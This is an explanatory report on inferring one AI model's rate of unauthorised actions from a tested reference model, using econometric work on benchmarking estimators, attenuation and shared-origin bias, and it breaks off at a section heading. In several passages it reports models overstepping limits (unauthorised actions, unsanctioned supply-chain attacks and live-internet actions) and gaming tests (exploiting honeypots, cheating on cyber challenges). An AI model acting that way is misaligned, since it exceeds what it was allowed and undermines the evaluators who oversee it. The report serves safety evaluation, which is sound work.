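# Estimating an AI system's behaviour from a reference system, and the bias from shared origins

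## What does it mean to estimate one system's behaviour from another's?

Estimating an AI system's behaviour from a reference system means using results from a system that has been measured, the reference, to infer how another system, the target, behaves when there are few or no measurements of it. Developers and outside evaluators of AI models do this often, because tests are expensive and new models arrive quickly. Economists have long used a similar method, substituting figures for United States industries for those of the same industries in countries with little data. The substitute is imperfect in both fields. The reference and target also tend to resemble each other for historical reasons, which can make the estimate more or less accurate.

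Suppose a laboratory has tested one of its models, R, over thousands of runs for unauthorised actions, meaning steps that fall outside the scope of the task or that the instructions forbid. It has also built a newer model, T, that nobody has tested this way. The laboratory is due to decide whether to release T and has to estimate how often T will take unauthorised actions, and R's test results are the obvious place to start.

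An older model's behaviour can be a poor guide to a newer model's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for four related models on a test in which an AI agent may come across a message board used by what look like other agents. Among the runs in which the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, carried out a specified unauthorised action in 52%. GPT-6 Sol did so in 11%, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna never did. A laboratory with only GPT-5.6 Sol's results would have expected Astra to take the action in about half of such runs. An estimate based on older models can also be too low. In simulations that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 28 September 2026, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

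### Three tasks with one description

"Estimating one system from another" can mean at least three tasks, which go wrong in different ways. We call them carrying over, score prediction and driver estimation.

Carrying over is the simplest method. The laboratory uses R's rate as its estimate for T, perhaps with a margin, on the claim that T is enough like R in this behaviour. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, for instance, OpenAI generally treats the safety results of GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, because Pro is the same underlying model in a setting that does more computation in parallel while answering. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risk. OpenAI used a looser version of this method for GPT-6 Luna. It did not require Luna to take the tests for its "Critical" level of biological and chemical capability, because Luna had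 scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the lower "High" level. Sol had stayed below the Critical thresholds, so OpenAI in effect carried over an upper limit rather than a rate. This is sound if Luna would also score below Sol on the Critical tests, which is plausible but not certain.

Score prediction uses results from many tested systems and a little evidence from the target itself. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the usual setup in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. For each of 19 collections of questions, they gathered full results from at least 84 models. They then treated some of the models as targets and tried to estimate each target's score on the whole collection from no more than 50 of its answers. The estimate comes from a statistical model, fitted to the fully tested systems, that relates results on those questions to overall scores. This assumes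 that the same relation holds for the target.

Driver estimation aims to find what causes a behaviour, and no single target matters much in it. Suppose an evaluator suspects that more reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes models take unauthorised actions mainly on tasks that are hard for them. To check this, the evaluator needs to know each model's rate of unauthorised actions on each kind of task, how much reinforcement learning each model had, and how difficult each kind of task is for each model. If difficulty figures exist only for R, the evaluator may be tempted to use them for every model.

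Economists regularly take this shortcut. *Estimating Cross-Industry Cross-Country Interaction Models Using Benchmark Industry Characteristics* (Ciccone and Papaioannou, 2022) lists almost 90 applications of the kind of model in which it occurs. The paper analyses the shortcut as the "benchmarking estimator", a regression that uses one reference unit's characteristics for all units. In one of its main examples, Rajan and Zingales studied whether industries that depend on outside finance grow relatively faster in countries with developed financial systems. They took each industry's dependence from US data. The paper does not cover AI systems. Replacing countries with AI models and industries with kinds of task is an inference from the structure of the problem, and apparently nobody has yet published such an application.

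The difference between the tasks matters most when an estimate is wrong. A bad carry-over gives one wrong number, which a later test of T reveals. Testing T alone may well not correct a bad driver estimate, because the error is a wrong belief about what causes the behaviour, such as the belief that less reinforcement learning would stop the overstepping.

The word "benchmark" has two meanings here. Ciccone and Papaioannou use it for a reference unit, the country whose data stand in for the rest. AI researchers use it for a collection of questions or tasks, which Zhang and colleagues define formally as a triplet of data, models under evaluation and a metric. From here on, "reference system" replaces "benchmark" in the economists' sense, and "test set" replaces it in the AI researchers' sense. "Benchmark" remains only in titles and established names such as the benchmarking estimator.

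### Why evaluators accept a stand-in

The most obvious reason to estimate a system's behaviour instead of measuring it is that measuring can take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues cite a model with 176 billion parameters that took 4,200 hours of graphics-processor time to evaluate on HELM, a large multi-task test set. Estimates could reduce the need to repeat that work for every new model and every new version of a test set.

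Lack of access is another obstacle. An outside evaluator may be unable to run T before its release, and access can be limited even inside a laboratory. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, tightened access to them, and paused internal workloads that did not comply with its new safeguards. The kind of obstacle also affects which methods an evaluator can use. An evaluator who is short of money can still pay for 50 questions and try score prediction, but one with no access to T has no answers from it and must use carrying over instead.

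Deadlines are another reason to estimate one system's behaviour from another's. BISI's commentary on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a trade-off for developers between speed to market and thorough safety testing. Sometimes the decision to release comes before the testing. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. Mahajan objected in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that only Thinking had a system card and that Pro, as far as anyone outside could tell, had no safety evaluation of its own. If that is right, anyone who wanted to judge Pro's safety had to apply the results for Thinking, without a stated argument for doing so.

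### A worked example with invented scores

A small table can introduce a few statistical terms used in the rest of this report. Suppose someone eventually tests T alongside R on five kinds of task and finds these rates of unauthorised action (the numbers are invented).

| Kind of task | R's rate (%) | T's rate (%) | Line's value for T (%) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing and clean-up | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
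| Web research | 4 | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Data analysis | 6 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Software repair | 8 | 14 | 13 | +1 |
| Network administration | 10 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Variance measures how widely a set of values spreads. It is calculated by squaring each value's distance from the average, then averaging the squares. R's distances are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so its variance is 8, and the same calculation gives 19.2 for T.

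Correlation measures how closely two sets of values rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaging the product of R's distance and T's distance over all the rows gives the covariance, 12. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two variances gives a correlation of about 0.97.

The regression slope is the number of points by which T's rate rises, on average, for each additional point of R's. It equals the covariance divided by R's variance: 12/8 = 1.5. The straight line that fits the five rows best is therefore

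T's rate = 1 + 1.5 × R's rate.

A residual is the actual rate minus the rate the line predicts. On data analysis, the line predicts 10% and T's actual rate is 8%, so the residual is −2 percentage points.

Even with a correlation of 0.97, R's results can't simply be carried over to T, because correlation measures whether the two systems' results follow the same pattern, not whether they are at the same level. R oversteps in 6% of runs on average and T in 10%, so using R's figure for T would give an estimate four points too low. This gap is bias, the part of an error that remains on average however often one repeats the measurement. Random error comes from chance variation in a limited number of runs. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n runs, so halving it takes four times as many. With 400 independent runs, an estimate of a true 6% rate is typically off by about 1.2 points; with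 1,600 runs, by about 0.6. A million runs on R would measure R's rate almost perfectly, but the estimate for T would still be four points too low, despite its very small reported margin of error.

R's own figure can also be biased if the tests fail to elicit behaviour that the model would show elsewhere. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A measured rate of zero for R may therefore be too low, even before anyone uses it to estimate another system's behaviour.

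Each row above is a kind of task. In score prediction, each row is a whole system, and in driver estimation, each row is a system paired with a kind of task. The terms mean the same thing in all three cases.

### Capability and propensity

How well R predicts T also depends on the kind of property being estimated. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Either can occur without the other. CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, gives the example of a system that can write malicious code but does so only when somebody specifically asks. Conversely, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) found that models under pressure frequently chose high-risk tools for actions they were not capable of carrying out unaided.

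Capability and propensity also affect success differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the chance of success on a task as always rising with capability, but as high only when a propensity is within a certain range, since too much of the tendency can do as much harm as too little. Its example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious system and a reckless one both miss the best option.

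This matters for the ceiling that OpenAI carried over to GPT-6 Luna. If a model is weaker than R in every respect, R's failure at a dangerous task is some reason to expect that model to fail too. The same inference doesn't work for propensities. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol is a less capable hacker than Astra but was much more likely to overstep on the message-board test.

Tests can easily mix up capability and propensity. Another of OpenAI's evaluations gives agents very hard hacking problems along with a honeypot, a decoy that they can exploit illegitimately. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited it in 53.0% of cases and its smaller sibling GPT-5.6 Luna in 9.9%, a fivefold gap. Sol attempted to exploit it in 59.6% of cases and Luna in 19.7%. So Sol tried three times as often, and about nine in ten of its attempts succeeded, compared with about half of Luna's. The attempt rate is closer to a propensity and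 the success rate per attempt closer to a capability, but the attempt rate also depends on capability, because a model has to notice the decoy before it can try to exploit it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues address this problem by writing deliberately easy questions, on which lack of ability should hardly affect the answer.

### Shared origin

R and T in the opening case have a shared origin because they come from one laboratory. Systems have a shared origin if they share a developer, a base model (the network after its general first training, which a developer can turn into several products), a teacher model (one whose outputs are used to train another) or a body of training data. They can share one of these without sharing the others. For example, two companies may build on the same openly available base model, and one company may train two base models from scratch.

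GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are about as close as two systems can be. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna share a developer and a generation, but their honeypot attempts differ by a factor of three. Models from different developers can behave fairly similarly. On AISI's cybersecurity tests, as reported in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. They can also behave very differently. AISI investigated one cyber challenge that it had run 122 times across several models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests are too different for the gaps to be comparable, and the last figures are counts, not rates. Still, knowing whether two models share a developer is clearly not enough to tell whether they behave similarly.

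We would still expect a related system to be better evidence than an unrelated one. If T has R's base model, it may well share some of R's habits, including odd ones that no other system has. This is an advantage for carrying over, but it may not be for driver estimation, because R then stands in well for related systems and badly for all others. Ciccone and Papaioannou show that this unevenness can inflate an estimated effect, or produce one where there is none, when the units most like the reference in the stand-in measurement are also like it in other respects. When does a common origin make the reference more informative, and when does it make it misleading?

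## How does one reference stand in for many systems, and why does that weaken the estimated effect?

In the benchmarking estimator, anything unusual about the reference country becomes an error in the data for every other country. Such errors normally shrink an estimated effect towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation. Two well-known studies show why researchers have accepted this attenuation.

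### American industries as stand-ins for everyone else's

Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Financial Dependence and Growth*, asked whether developed financial markets help economies grow. Other researchers had found that countries with more developed financial sectors tend to grow faster, but a third factor, such as a habit of saving, might raise both, or lenders might expand where they expect growth. Rajan and Zingales therefore tested a mechanism. If developed markets make it cheaper for firms to raise outside money, they should help most in industries that need a lot of it. In a large sample of countries over the 1980s, those industries did grow relatively faster where markets were more developed.

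This test needs a figure for each industry's dependence on outside finance. Rajan and Zingales (1996), in the working-paper version, base this figure on the gap between what firms invest and the cash their operations bring in, calculated for listed US firms. They used US firms partly because data was lacking elsewhere. The better reason was that large listed US firms can raise money about as easily as any firms in the world, so what they raise is close to what they want. In general, the amount firms raise also depends on what lenders in their country supply, which is what the study examines.

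The shortcut assumes that industries differ in their need for finance for technological reasons, such as the scale of a first project or the wait before it earns anything. If pharmaceuticals need a larger initial investment than textiles in the United States, they must also need a larger one in Korea, though the levels can differ between countries. Rajan and Zingales argued that if this assumption failed, their tests would lose power but their findings would not necessarily be biased. Whether that is right depends on which countries the American figures fit badly.

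Nunn (2007), in *Relationship-Specificity, Incomplete Contracts, and the Pattern of Trade*, used the same design to study courts. Some products need customised inputs, which are worth much less to anyone but the intended buyer. Suppliers hesitate to invest in making these inputs if the buyer can break the contract without consequences. Countries that enforce contracts well should therefore export relatively more of the products that rely on them.

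To measure this reliance, Nunn used the 1997 US input–output table, which lists what each industry buys from every other. He calculated the share of each industry's inputs, by value, that have neither an organised exchange nor a published reference price. The share is 0.024 for poultry processing and 0.980 for cars and light trucks. He then applied these American shares to 222 industries in 146 countries. If his estimate is causal, enforcing contracts as well as Taiwan does would raise Thailand's computer exports from $2.83 billion to $6.97 billion a year.

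Nunn had to assume that every country uses the same inputs as the United States, because few countries publish such detailed tables. He checked this with coarser tables covering 57 industries, and got similar results when he kept only the countries whose tables were most like the American one. That is reassuring, but two countries can look alike across 57 broad industries and still differ within them.

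### The model and its two regressions

Ciccone and Papaioannou describe both studies with one equation:

y_in = (α + βx_n) × z_in + noise

Here i is an industry and n is a country. The outcome y_in is the industry's growth or exports in that country, z_in is the industry characteristic (such as its reliance on customised inputs), and x_n is the country characteristic (such as the quality of its courts). α is the effect of z on the outcome in a country where x is zero, and β is how much each additional unit of x strengthens that effect. Both studies estimate β. The noise term also includes a constant for each country and each industry, so the estimate isn't affected if a country exports a lot of everything or an industry is large everywhere.

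The industry characteristic has three parts:

z_in = z_n + z_i + e_in

The first, z_n, raises or lowers all of a country's industries equally, and the country's constant absorbs it. The second, z_i, is what an industry shares across all countries. The last, e_in, is how far that industry in that country deviates from the common pattern. For example, carmakers in one country might buy far more standardised parts than carmakers elsewhere.

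When the reference country's z replaces every other country's, the benchmarking estimator is equivalent to two regressions. The first, run separately within each country, regresses outcomes across industries on the reference country's z and gives one slope per country. The second regresses those slopes on x, and its slope is the estimate of β. In Nunn's case, this estimate is positive if exports follow the American input shares more closely in countries with better courts.

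The same equation can describe AI systems, although this translation is again an inference:

| Symbol | In Nunn's study | For AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| i | Industry | Test situation |
| n | Country | AI system |
| z_in | Reliance on customised inputs | Pressure that the situation puts on the system |
| x_n | Quality of contract enforcement | A property such as the amount of agentic training |
| y_in | Exports (in logarithms) | Rate of unsafe action |

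Agentic training means training to carry out long tasks with tools. One measurable definition of pressure is how often the system fails a task when it can use only permitted means. Some systems fail more often at everything (z_n), some situations are hard for all systems (z_i), and each system has trouble with a few situations that others manage easily (e_in). A positive β would mean pressure raises the rate of unsafe action more in systems with more agentic training.

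Suppose the laboratory from the opening example has measured pressure only on R. It can still run the first regression for every system whose unsafe actions it has counted, using R's pressure each time, and then compare the slopes. One weakness of the translation is that a straight line can't fit everywhere, because a rate can't fall below 0%. A system that never takes unsafe actions has a slope of zero however much pressure it is under.

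### Why the slope shrinks

Four test situations with invented numbers are enough to show attenuation:

| Situation | T's pressure | R's deviation | R's pressure | T's rate of unsafe action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −1 | 7 | 16 |
| B | 8 | +1 | 9 | 16 |
| C | 12 | −1 | 11 | 24 |
| D | 12 | +1 | 13 | 24 |
| Average | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

T's rate is always twice its pressure, so the true slope is 2. This is the covariance of T's pressure with its rate, 8, divided by the variance of its pressure, 4. If an evaluator has only R's pressure, the covariance is still 8, because R's deviations are uncorrelated with T's rate. But the deviations add their own variance of 1, so R's pressure has a variance of 5 and the estimated slope is 8/5 = 1.6. On a graph, the deviations would spread the points sideways and flatten the line through them.

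The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that reflects the quantity we want to measure. R's pressure has a reliability of 4/5, or 0.8, as a measure of T's. According to *Regression dilution bias*, which covers correction methods for medical research, the observed slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability. This holds if the measurement errors are unrelated to both the true values and any errors in the outcome.

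*Random measurement error and regression dilution bias* distinguishes errors in a supposed cause, which flatten a slope, from errors in the outcome alone, which do not. If the laboratory had counted T's unsafe actions over only a few runs, the points would scatter up and down, but the line would keep its slope on average.

The slope of slopes shrinks in the same way. Let T have one unit of agentic training, and let another system, V, have three units and a true slope of 4. The slope rises by 2 over two units of training, so β is 1. With R's pressure in place of their own, the two estimated slopes are 1.6 and 3.2, and the estimate of β is (3.2 − 1.6)/2 = 0.8. In general, as Ciccone and Papaioannou show, when the deviations of different countries are unrelated the benchmarking estimator tends towards

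β(1 − s),

where s is the deviations' share of the variance in the reference's figures, here 1/5. T and V may have deviations of their own too. As long as these are unrelated to R's, they make the estimate noisier but don't change what it tends towards. If s were 0.5, the estimate would be half the true effect.

Adding more situations wouldn't remove this bias, and more runs on R would reduce only the part caused by chance error in R's figures. If a small number of runs had added another unit of variance, the reliability would be 4/6, or about 0.67. Unlimited runs would restore it only to 0.8, because the rest of the error is a real difference between R and the other systems. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* makes a similar point about correlations: more observations do not remove the shrinkage caused by errors in each one.

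The laboratory also cannot find s from R's results alone, because they show the total variance of 5 but not how it divides into 4 and 1. It would have to measure pressure on at least one other system. If the two systems' deviations are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between their pressures is an estimate of 1 − s. If the systems share part of their deviations, the correlation will be higher, and R will look like a better stand-in for unrelated systems than it is.

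Attenuation can occur even when the systems' deviations are related. The 2016 revision of *Estimating cross-industry cross-country models using benchmark industry characteristics* (Ciccone and Papaioannou, 2010) considers a reference country that resembles all the others equally. The estimate is then β multiplied by the correlation between the reference's characteristics and any other country's. If half of R's deviation carried over on average to every other system, that correlation and the estimate would both be 0.9 in the four-situation example. The argument does require R to be an equally good stand-in for every system, or at least not a better one for systems with more of x. Rajan and Zingales's defence of their shortcut requires this too.

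### Who benefits from an estimate that is too small?

Economists have often treated attenuation as a safe error. Ciccone and Papaioannou trace this view to Rajan and Zingales, who pointed out that attenuation makes it harder to find support for the hypothesis they were testing. An effect that shows up despite it is probably real, and probably larger than the estimate.

This reasoning suits an evaluator who is trying to show that agentic training makes systems more sensitive to pressure. It doesn't help when the evaluator finds little or no effect. A developer might cite that result as evidence that the training is harmless, and the "conservative" error may then let a dangerous training method through. For example, with s at 0.5, a true β of 1 appears as 0.5, and a study too small to distinguish 0.5 from zero will report no clear effect.

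Attenuation is also guaranteed only when the badly measured cause is the only explanatory variable in the regression. Researchers usually include others, as Nunn did with skills and capital. Suppose the laboratory adds the length of each task, which has no effect on T's unsafe actions but has a correlation of 0.5 with T's pressure. Suppose length also has a variance of 4 and is unrelated to R's deviations. The estimated effect of pressure then falls from 1.6 to 1.5, while length gets an effect of 0.25 because it partly replaces the information about T's pressure that R's figures lack. The laboratory might conclude that shorter tasks are safer, although shortening them would not reduce T's unsafe actions.

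### Two cases in which the slope needs no correction

The slope shrank because R's figures contain deviations that T's pressure doesn't. If the deviations are in T's pressure instead, the slope doesn't shrink. Suppose the evaluator uses the common pressure of the four situations (8, 8, 12 and 12), while T's actual pressures are 7, 9, 11 and 13. T's rates are still twice its pressures, so they are now 14%, 18%, 22% and 26%. Their covariance with the common pressure is again 8, but the variance of the common pressure is only 4, so the slope is 8/4 = 2, which is correct.

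Statisticians call this Berkson error, after Berkson, who described it in *Are There Two Regressions?* (1950). His case was an experiment in which the researcher sets the value of the supposed cause. McGill University's *Highlights / Key Concepts in NKNW4 Chapter 4* (1999) gives the example of a thermostat set to 22°C. The researcher records 22 and the actual temperature varies around it, whereas with ordinary measurement error the recorded value varies around the actual one.

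Averages can also produce Berkson error. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a study of radon exposure that assigned people without a measurement their area's average. If those averages are exact, and individual exposure varies by the same amount within every area, using them doesn't bias the slope in a simple linear regression. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* gives a similar example of islands contaminated by a nuclear accident, with many measurements on each island.

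For AI systems, this suggests using the average pressure on several reference systems instead of the pressure on R alone. If the deviations are unrelated, averaging over four systems cuts their variance from 1 to 0.25 and raises the reliability from 0.8 to about 0.94. Averaging over four versions of one base model would reduce the variance less, because the deviations they share would remain in the average.

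Predicted values behave like averages. Arslan (2026) found this in *Berkson Error* when a colleague asked why the slopes on his model's synthetic estimates were 1 and not attenuated. The regression that produced the estimates had already shrunk them. An evaluator could do this deliberately by measuring T's pressure in a sample of situations and predicting the rest from R's. In the four-situation example, T's pressure rises by 0.8 for each unit of R's, so using the predicted pressure as the cause gives a slope of 1.6/0.8, which is 2 again.

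Berkson error still makes the estimate less precise. *Does Timing Matter?* reports experiments on simulated data sets of 50 points, in which both kinds of error widened the confidence intervals. In one experiment with Berkson error, the estimates were reasonable but the line fitted the data poorly.

If the laboratory only wants to predict T's rate in new situations from R's pressure, 1.6 is the right slope. In situation D, R's pressure is 13, three above average. A slope of 2 predicts a rate of 26% for T, and a slope of 1.6 predicts 24.8%. The actual rate is 24%, because part of R's high pressure is specific to R. Over all four rows, the smaller slope has an average squared error of 3.2, against 4 for the larger one, though it isn't closer in every row.

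So the right slope depends on the task. A slope of 1.6 is better for score prediction but wrong for driver estimation, since lowering T's pressure by one unit would lower its rate of unsafe action by two points. The predictive slope also holds only for situations from the same population. If pressure varied much more in the new situations, with a variance of 16 instead of 4, R's quirks would make up a smaller share of the differences and the best slope for prediction would be about 1.88.

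### Spearman's correction and how it fails

If the laboratory knows the reliability and wants the causal slope, it can divide 1.6 by 0.8 to get 2. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a similar correction for correlations in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Unrelated errors do not change the covariance of two measures, but they increase the variance of each, which makes the correlation too small. The formula removes the extra variance. For example, an evaluator might find a correlation of 0.42 between scores for pressure and scores for unsafe behaviour, with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. Dividing 0.42 by the square root of 0.7 × 0.6, which is about 0.65, gives a correlation of about 0.65 between the underlying quantities.

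The formula met much opposition. Spearman (1910) defended it by arguing that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends on how efficiently someone measured the two things. This is a good argument for using the formula to study causes, but correcting a correlation doesn't improve anyone's predictions. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, lists cautions from the psychologist Muchinsky, including that the correction improves neither the measures nor their predictive power and is no substitute for precise measurement. An evaluator with the scores above still has to predict with a correlation of 0.42.

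More seriously, the formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Suppose the reliabilities are the same as before, but pressure and unsafe behaviour have no true correlation and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If each set of scores has a variance of 1, the error variances are 0.3 and 0.4. The observed correlation is then 0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.4), or about 0.17, and all of it comes from the errors. Spearman's formula divides this false correlation by 0.65, which increases it to 0.27.

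Related errors can even hide the direction of a relationship. *Repeated Measures Regression in Laboratory, Clinical and Environmental Research* gives the example of two kinds of blood cell, CD4 and CD8, which together make up nearly all of a person's lymphocytes. A person with a larger share of one must have a smaller share of the other, so the true relationship is negative. But dehydration concentrates the blood and raises both counts, which makes the estimated relationship more positive.

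In AI evaluation, related errors could easily come from a judge model, an AI model that scores other models' outputs. If one judge scores the same transcripts for both pressure and unsafe behaviour, and tends to give long transcripts high scores on both, the scores will rise and fall together even if pressure has no effect. Scoring everything twice with that judge wouldn't expose the problem, because the judge would repeat its mistakes and the agreement between rounds would make its scores look reliable. A second judge would be a better check, unless it was built on the same base model and made the same mistakes.

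## How can shared origins exaggerate an effect or create one that does not exist?

The benchmarking estimator underestimates an effect when the reference is an equally good stand-in for every unit, but the reference often suits some units better than others. If it is a better stand-in for units with more of the supposed cause, their slopes shrink less than the other units' slopes, and the resulting gap can look like an effect of that cause. A shared origin makes this likely because countries or AI systems with a common history tend to be alike in several ways.

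### An example with schools and courts

Ciccone and Papaioannou illustrate the problem with a hypothetical version of Nunn's study, in which courts have no effect on what a country exports. Human capital, the education and skills of the workforce, matters instead, because firms choose their technology to suit it. The American figures for customised inputs are correct for countries with high human capital, where firms use American technology, but partly wrong for other countries, where firms use different technologies.

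Suppose also that industries relying on customised inputs export more. Exports will then follow the American figures closely in countries with high human capital and only loosely elsewhere. If the countries with high human capital also tend to have better courts, exports will follow the American figures more closely where courts are better. Nunn was looking for this pattern, and an economist who found it would conclude that good courts favour industries that rely on customised inputs.

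The premise is plausible because Nunn found that industries with more customised inputs also use more human capital, so a country's level of education could well affect which inputs its firms choose. Rajan and Zingales's study has a similar weakness, because the technological changes that make American industries need outside money may resemble those in other rich countries more than those in poor ones.

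In a 2020 version of their paper, Ciccone and Papaioannou argue that the controls economists usually add to the regression, such as human capital, don't solve this problem. Controlling for human capital accounts for the possibility that educated countries export more from industries that need skilled workers. In the example, human capital has no such effect. It only determines how wrong the American figures are for each country, and the control doesn't correct those figures.

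For AI systems, a common developer or base model could play the same role as human capital, though this is again an inference. One developer's systems may have difficulty with the same situations because they were trained on the same data, and they may all have had a lot of agentic training because the developer trains them all the same way. If R is one of these systems, its pressure figures will best fit the systems with a lot of agentic training.

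### The bias formula, step by step

The formula includes the relatedness, ρ (rho), which measures how far the reference's peculiarities carry over to another unit. It is the correlation between the reference's deviations from the common pattern and the other unit's deviations. If T has a ρ of 1 with R, the same situations are unusually hard or easy for both systems, to the same degree. If ρ is 0, R's peculiarities don't help predict T's.

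Suppose R fails 6 percentage points more often in one situation than in another, while the gap common to all systems is 2 points. In Ciccone and Papaioannou's model, the best guess for T's gap is a weighted average of the two:

ρ × 6 + (1 − ρ) × 2.

This is 5 points for a relative with a ρ of 0.75 and 2 points for an unrelated system. An evaluator who uses R's figures for every system uses 6 points for both.

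The estimator first regresses each system's rate of unsafe action on R's pressure. Let R's pressure have a variance of 5, of which 3 comes from the common pattern and 2 from R's deviations. The share of the deviations, s, is then 0.4. An unrelated system has only the common part in common with R, so the covariance between its pressure and R's is 3, and its estimated slope is 3/5 of its true slope. For a system with a ρ of 1, the covariance is the full 5 and the estimated slope is correct. In general,

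estimated slope of system n = (α + βx_n) × (1 − s + sρ_n).

The first bracket is the system's true slope, and the second is the factor by which it shrinks.

The estimator then regresses these slopes on x, the amount of agentic training. With many situations, as Ciccone and Papaioannou show, the result tends towards

b = (1 − s)β + s(αA + βB),

where

A = Cov(x, ρ) / Var(x) and B = Cov(x, ρx) / Var(x).

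Cov and Var are the covariance and variance across systems. The term (1 − s)β is the attenuated effect that remains when all the systems are unrelated to R, and the rest of the expression comes from relatedness.

A is a regression slope that gives the average rise in relatedness to R for each additional unit of x. It is positive if the systems most like R also have more agentic training. A appears next to α, the effect that pressure would have in a system with no agentic training. This effect is the same in every system, but using R's figures hides more of it in systems less related to R. B is the corresponding slope for the product of ρ and x, and it applies in the same way to the part of the effect that depends on training.

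If every system is equally related to R, A is zero and B equals ρ. The formula then reduces to β(1 − s + sρ), the ordinary attenuation described earlier. If s is zero, R's figures fit every system and b equals β, no matter how the systems are related.

### Three invented comparisons

The bias is easiest to see by comparing two groups of systems: those made by R's developer, which all have a ρ of 1 with R, and those made by other developers, which all have a ρ of 0. In every row, s is 0.4, and each pair of numbers gives the value for the R's-developer group first.

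| Case | Agentic training, x | True slopes | Slopes on R's pressure | True β | Estimate b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Amplified | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 1.2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Reversed | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 1.8 | 1 | −0.2 |

In the spurious case, α is 1 and β is 0, so one more unit of pressure raises the rate of unsafe action by one percentage point in every system, whether or not it has had agentic training. But R's figures are wrong for the other developers' systems, so the estimated slope for those systems is only 0.6. The evaluator divides the gap of 0.4 by the difference in training, which is 1, gets 0.4, and wrongly concludes that agentic training makes systems more sensitive to pressure. The formula b = s × α × A also gives 0.4, since α and A are both 1.

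Adding more situations wouldn't remove this false effect, but choosing a different reference could reverse it. If the untrained systems all belong to one family and the evaluator takes a reference from that family, their slope is 1 and the trained systems' slope is 0.6. The estimate becomes −0.4, so agentic training seems to protect against pressure. Two evaluators with the same counts of unsafe actions could therefore reach opposite conclusions only because they used different developers' models as the reference.

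In the amplified case, α is 0 and β is 1, so training has a real effect. R's developer gives its systems three units and the other developers give theirs two. The true slopes are 3 and 2, a difference of 1. R's figures leave the first slope at 3 but reduce the second to 1.2, so the estimated difference is 1.8.

Ciccone and Papaioannou call this bias the hardest to understand intuitively, because none of the individual slopes is too large. The estimate exceeds the true effect because the lower slope shrinks and the higher one doesn't. Rearranging their result for two groups gives

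b = β + s × (true slope of the unrelated systems) / (difference in x),

which here is 1 + 0.4 × 2/1 = 1.8. The same equation gives 0.4 for the spurious case.

The bias is largest when the two groups differ only slightly in training, because the difference in x is in the denominator. If the other developers used 2.5 units instead of 2, the slopes on R's pressure would be 3 and 1.5, and b would be 3, three times the true effect. This is a problem for comparisons between developers with similar methods, which might otherwise seem the fairest.

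The number of systems in each group doesn't affect the bias. Suppose an evaluator has nine systems from R's developer and one from elsewhere. Their pressure figures have an average correlation of 0.96 with R's, yet the estimate in the amplified case is still 1.8. A high average resemblance to the reference therefore doesn't prevent the bias, which depends on whether the resemblance changes with x.

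The reversed case is the most worrying for safety. Training has the same real effect as in the amplified case, but R's developer uses less of it than other developers do. The estimated slope for the other developers' systems shrinks from its true value of 3 to 1.8, just below the slope of 2 for R's family. The evaluator would report that agentic training slightly reduces sensitivity to pressure, when the training actually increases it.

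### Which way the bias goes

If x has any real effect, a single number determines the kind of bias. Ciccone and Papaioannou write the formula as

b = β(1 − s + sδ), with δ = (α/β)A + B.

Their first proposition has three parts:

- If δ is between 0 and 1, the estimate has the right sign and is attenuated, except that at exactly 1 it is correct.
- If δ is greater than 1, the estimate has the right sign and is amplified.
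- If δ is below 0, the estimate may be too small, too large or of the wrong sign, depending on s.

δ is 3 in the amplified case above and −2 in the reversed case. When s is 0.4, the estimate's sign reverses if δ is below −1.5. When β is zero, δ is undefined and the entire estimate is the spurious effect sαA.

By the proposition, an imperfect reference does not always make a finding more conservative. An evaluator can assume that it does only with some reason to think that δ lies between 0 and 1. R's figures don't provide that reason, because δ depends on how R's relatedness to the other systems varies with their training.

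Ciccone and Papaioannou also re-estimated Nunn's effect under a range of assumptions about which countries could have related deviations. With his controls for human and physical capital, the estimate of δ was between 1.6 and 2.3 under some assumptions, and the corrected effect was up to a quarter smaller than the benchmarking estimate of 6.4. Under others, the estimate of δ was about zero and the corrected effect was about 10% larger. So the bias was modest here, but its direction depended on the assumptions.

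AI systems could easily have a larger bias. A is large when a small change in x coincides with a large drop in relatedness. AI models come in families that share a base model, so relatedness may drop suddenly from one family to the next. Developers also choose training methods for many of their models at once, so x may change where relatedness drops.

### Why a related reference is still useful

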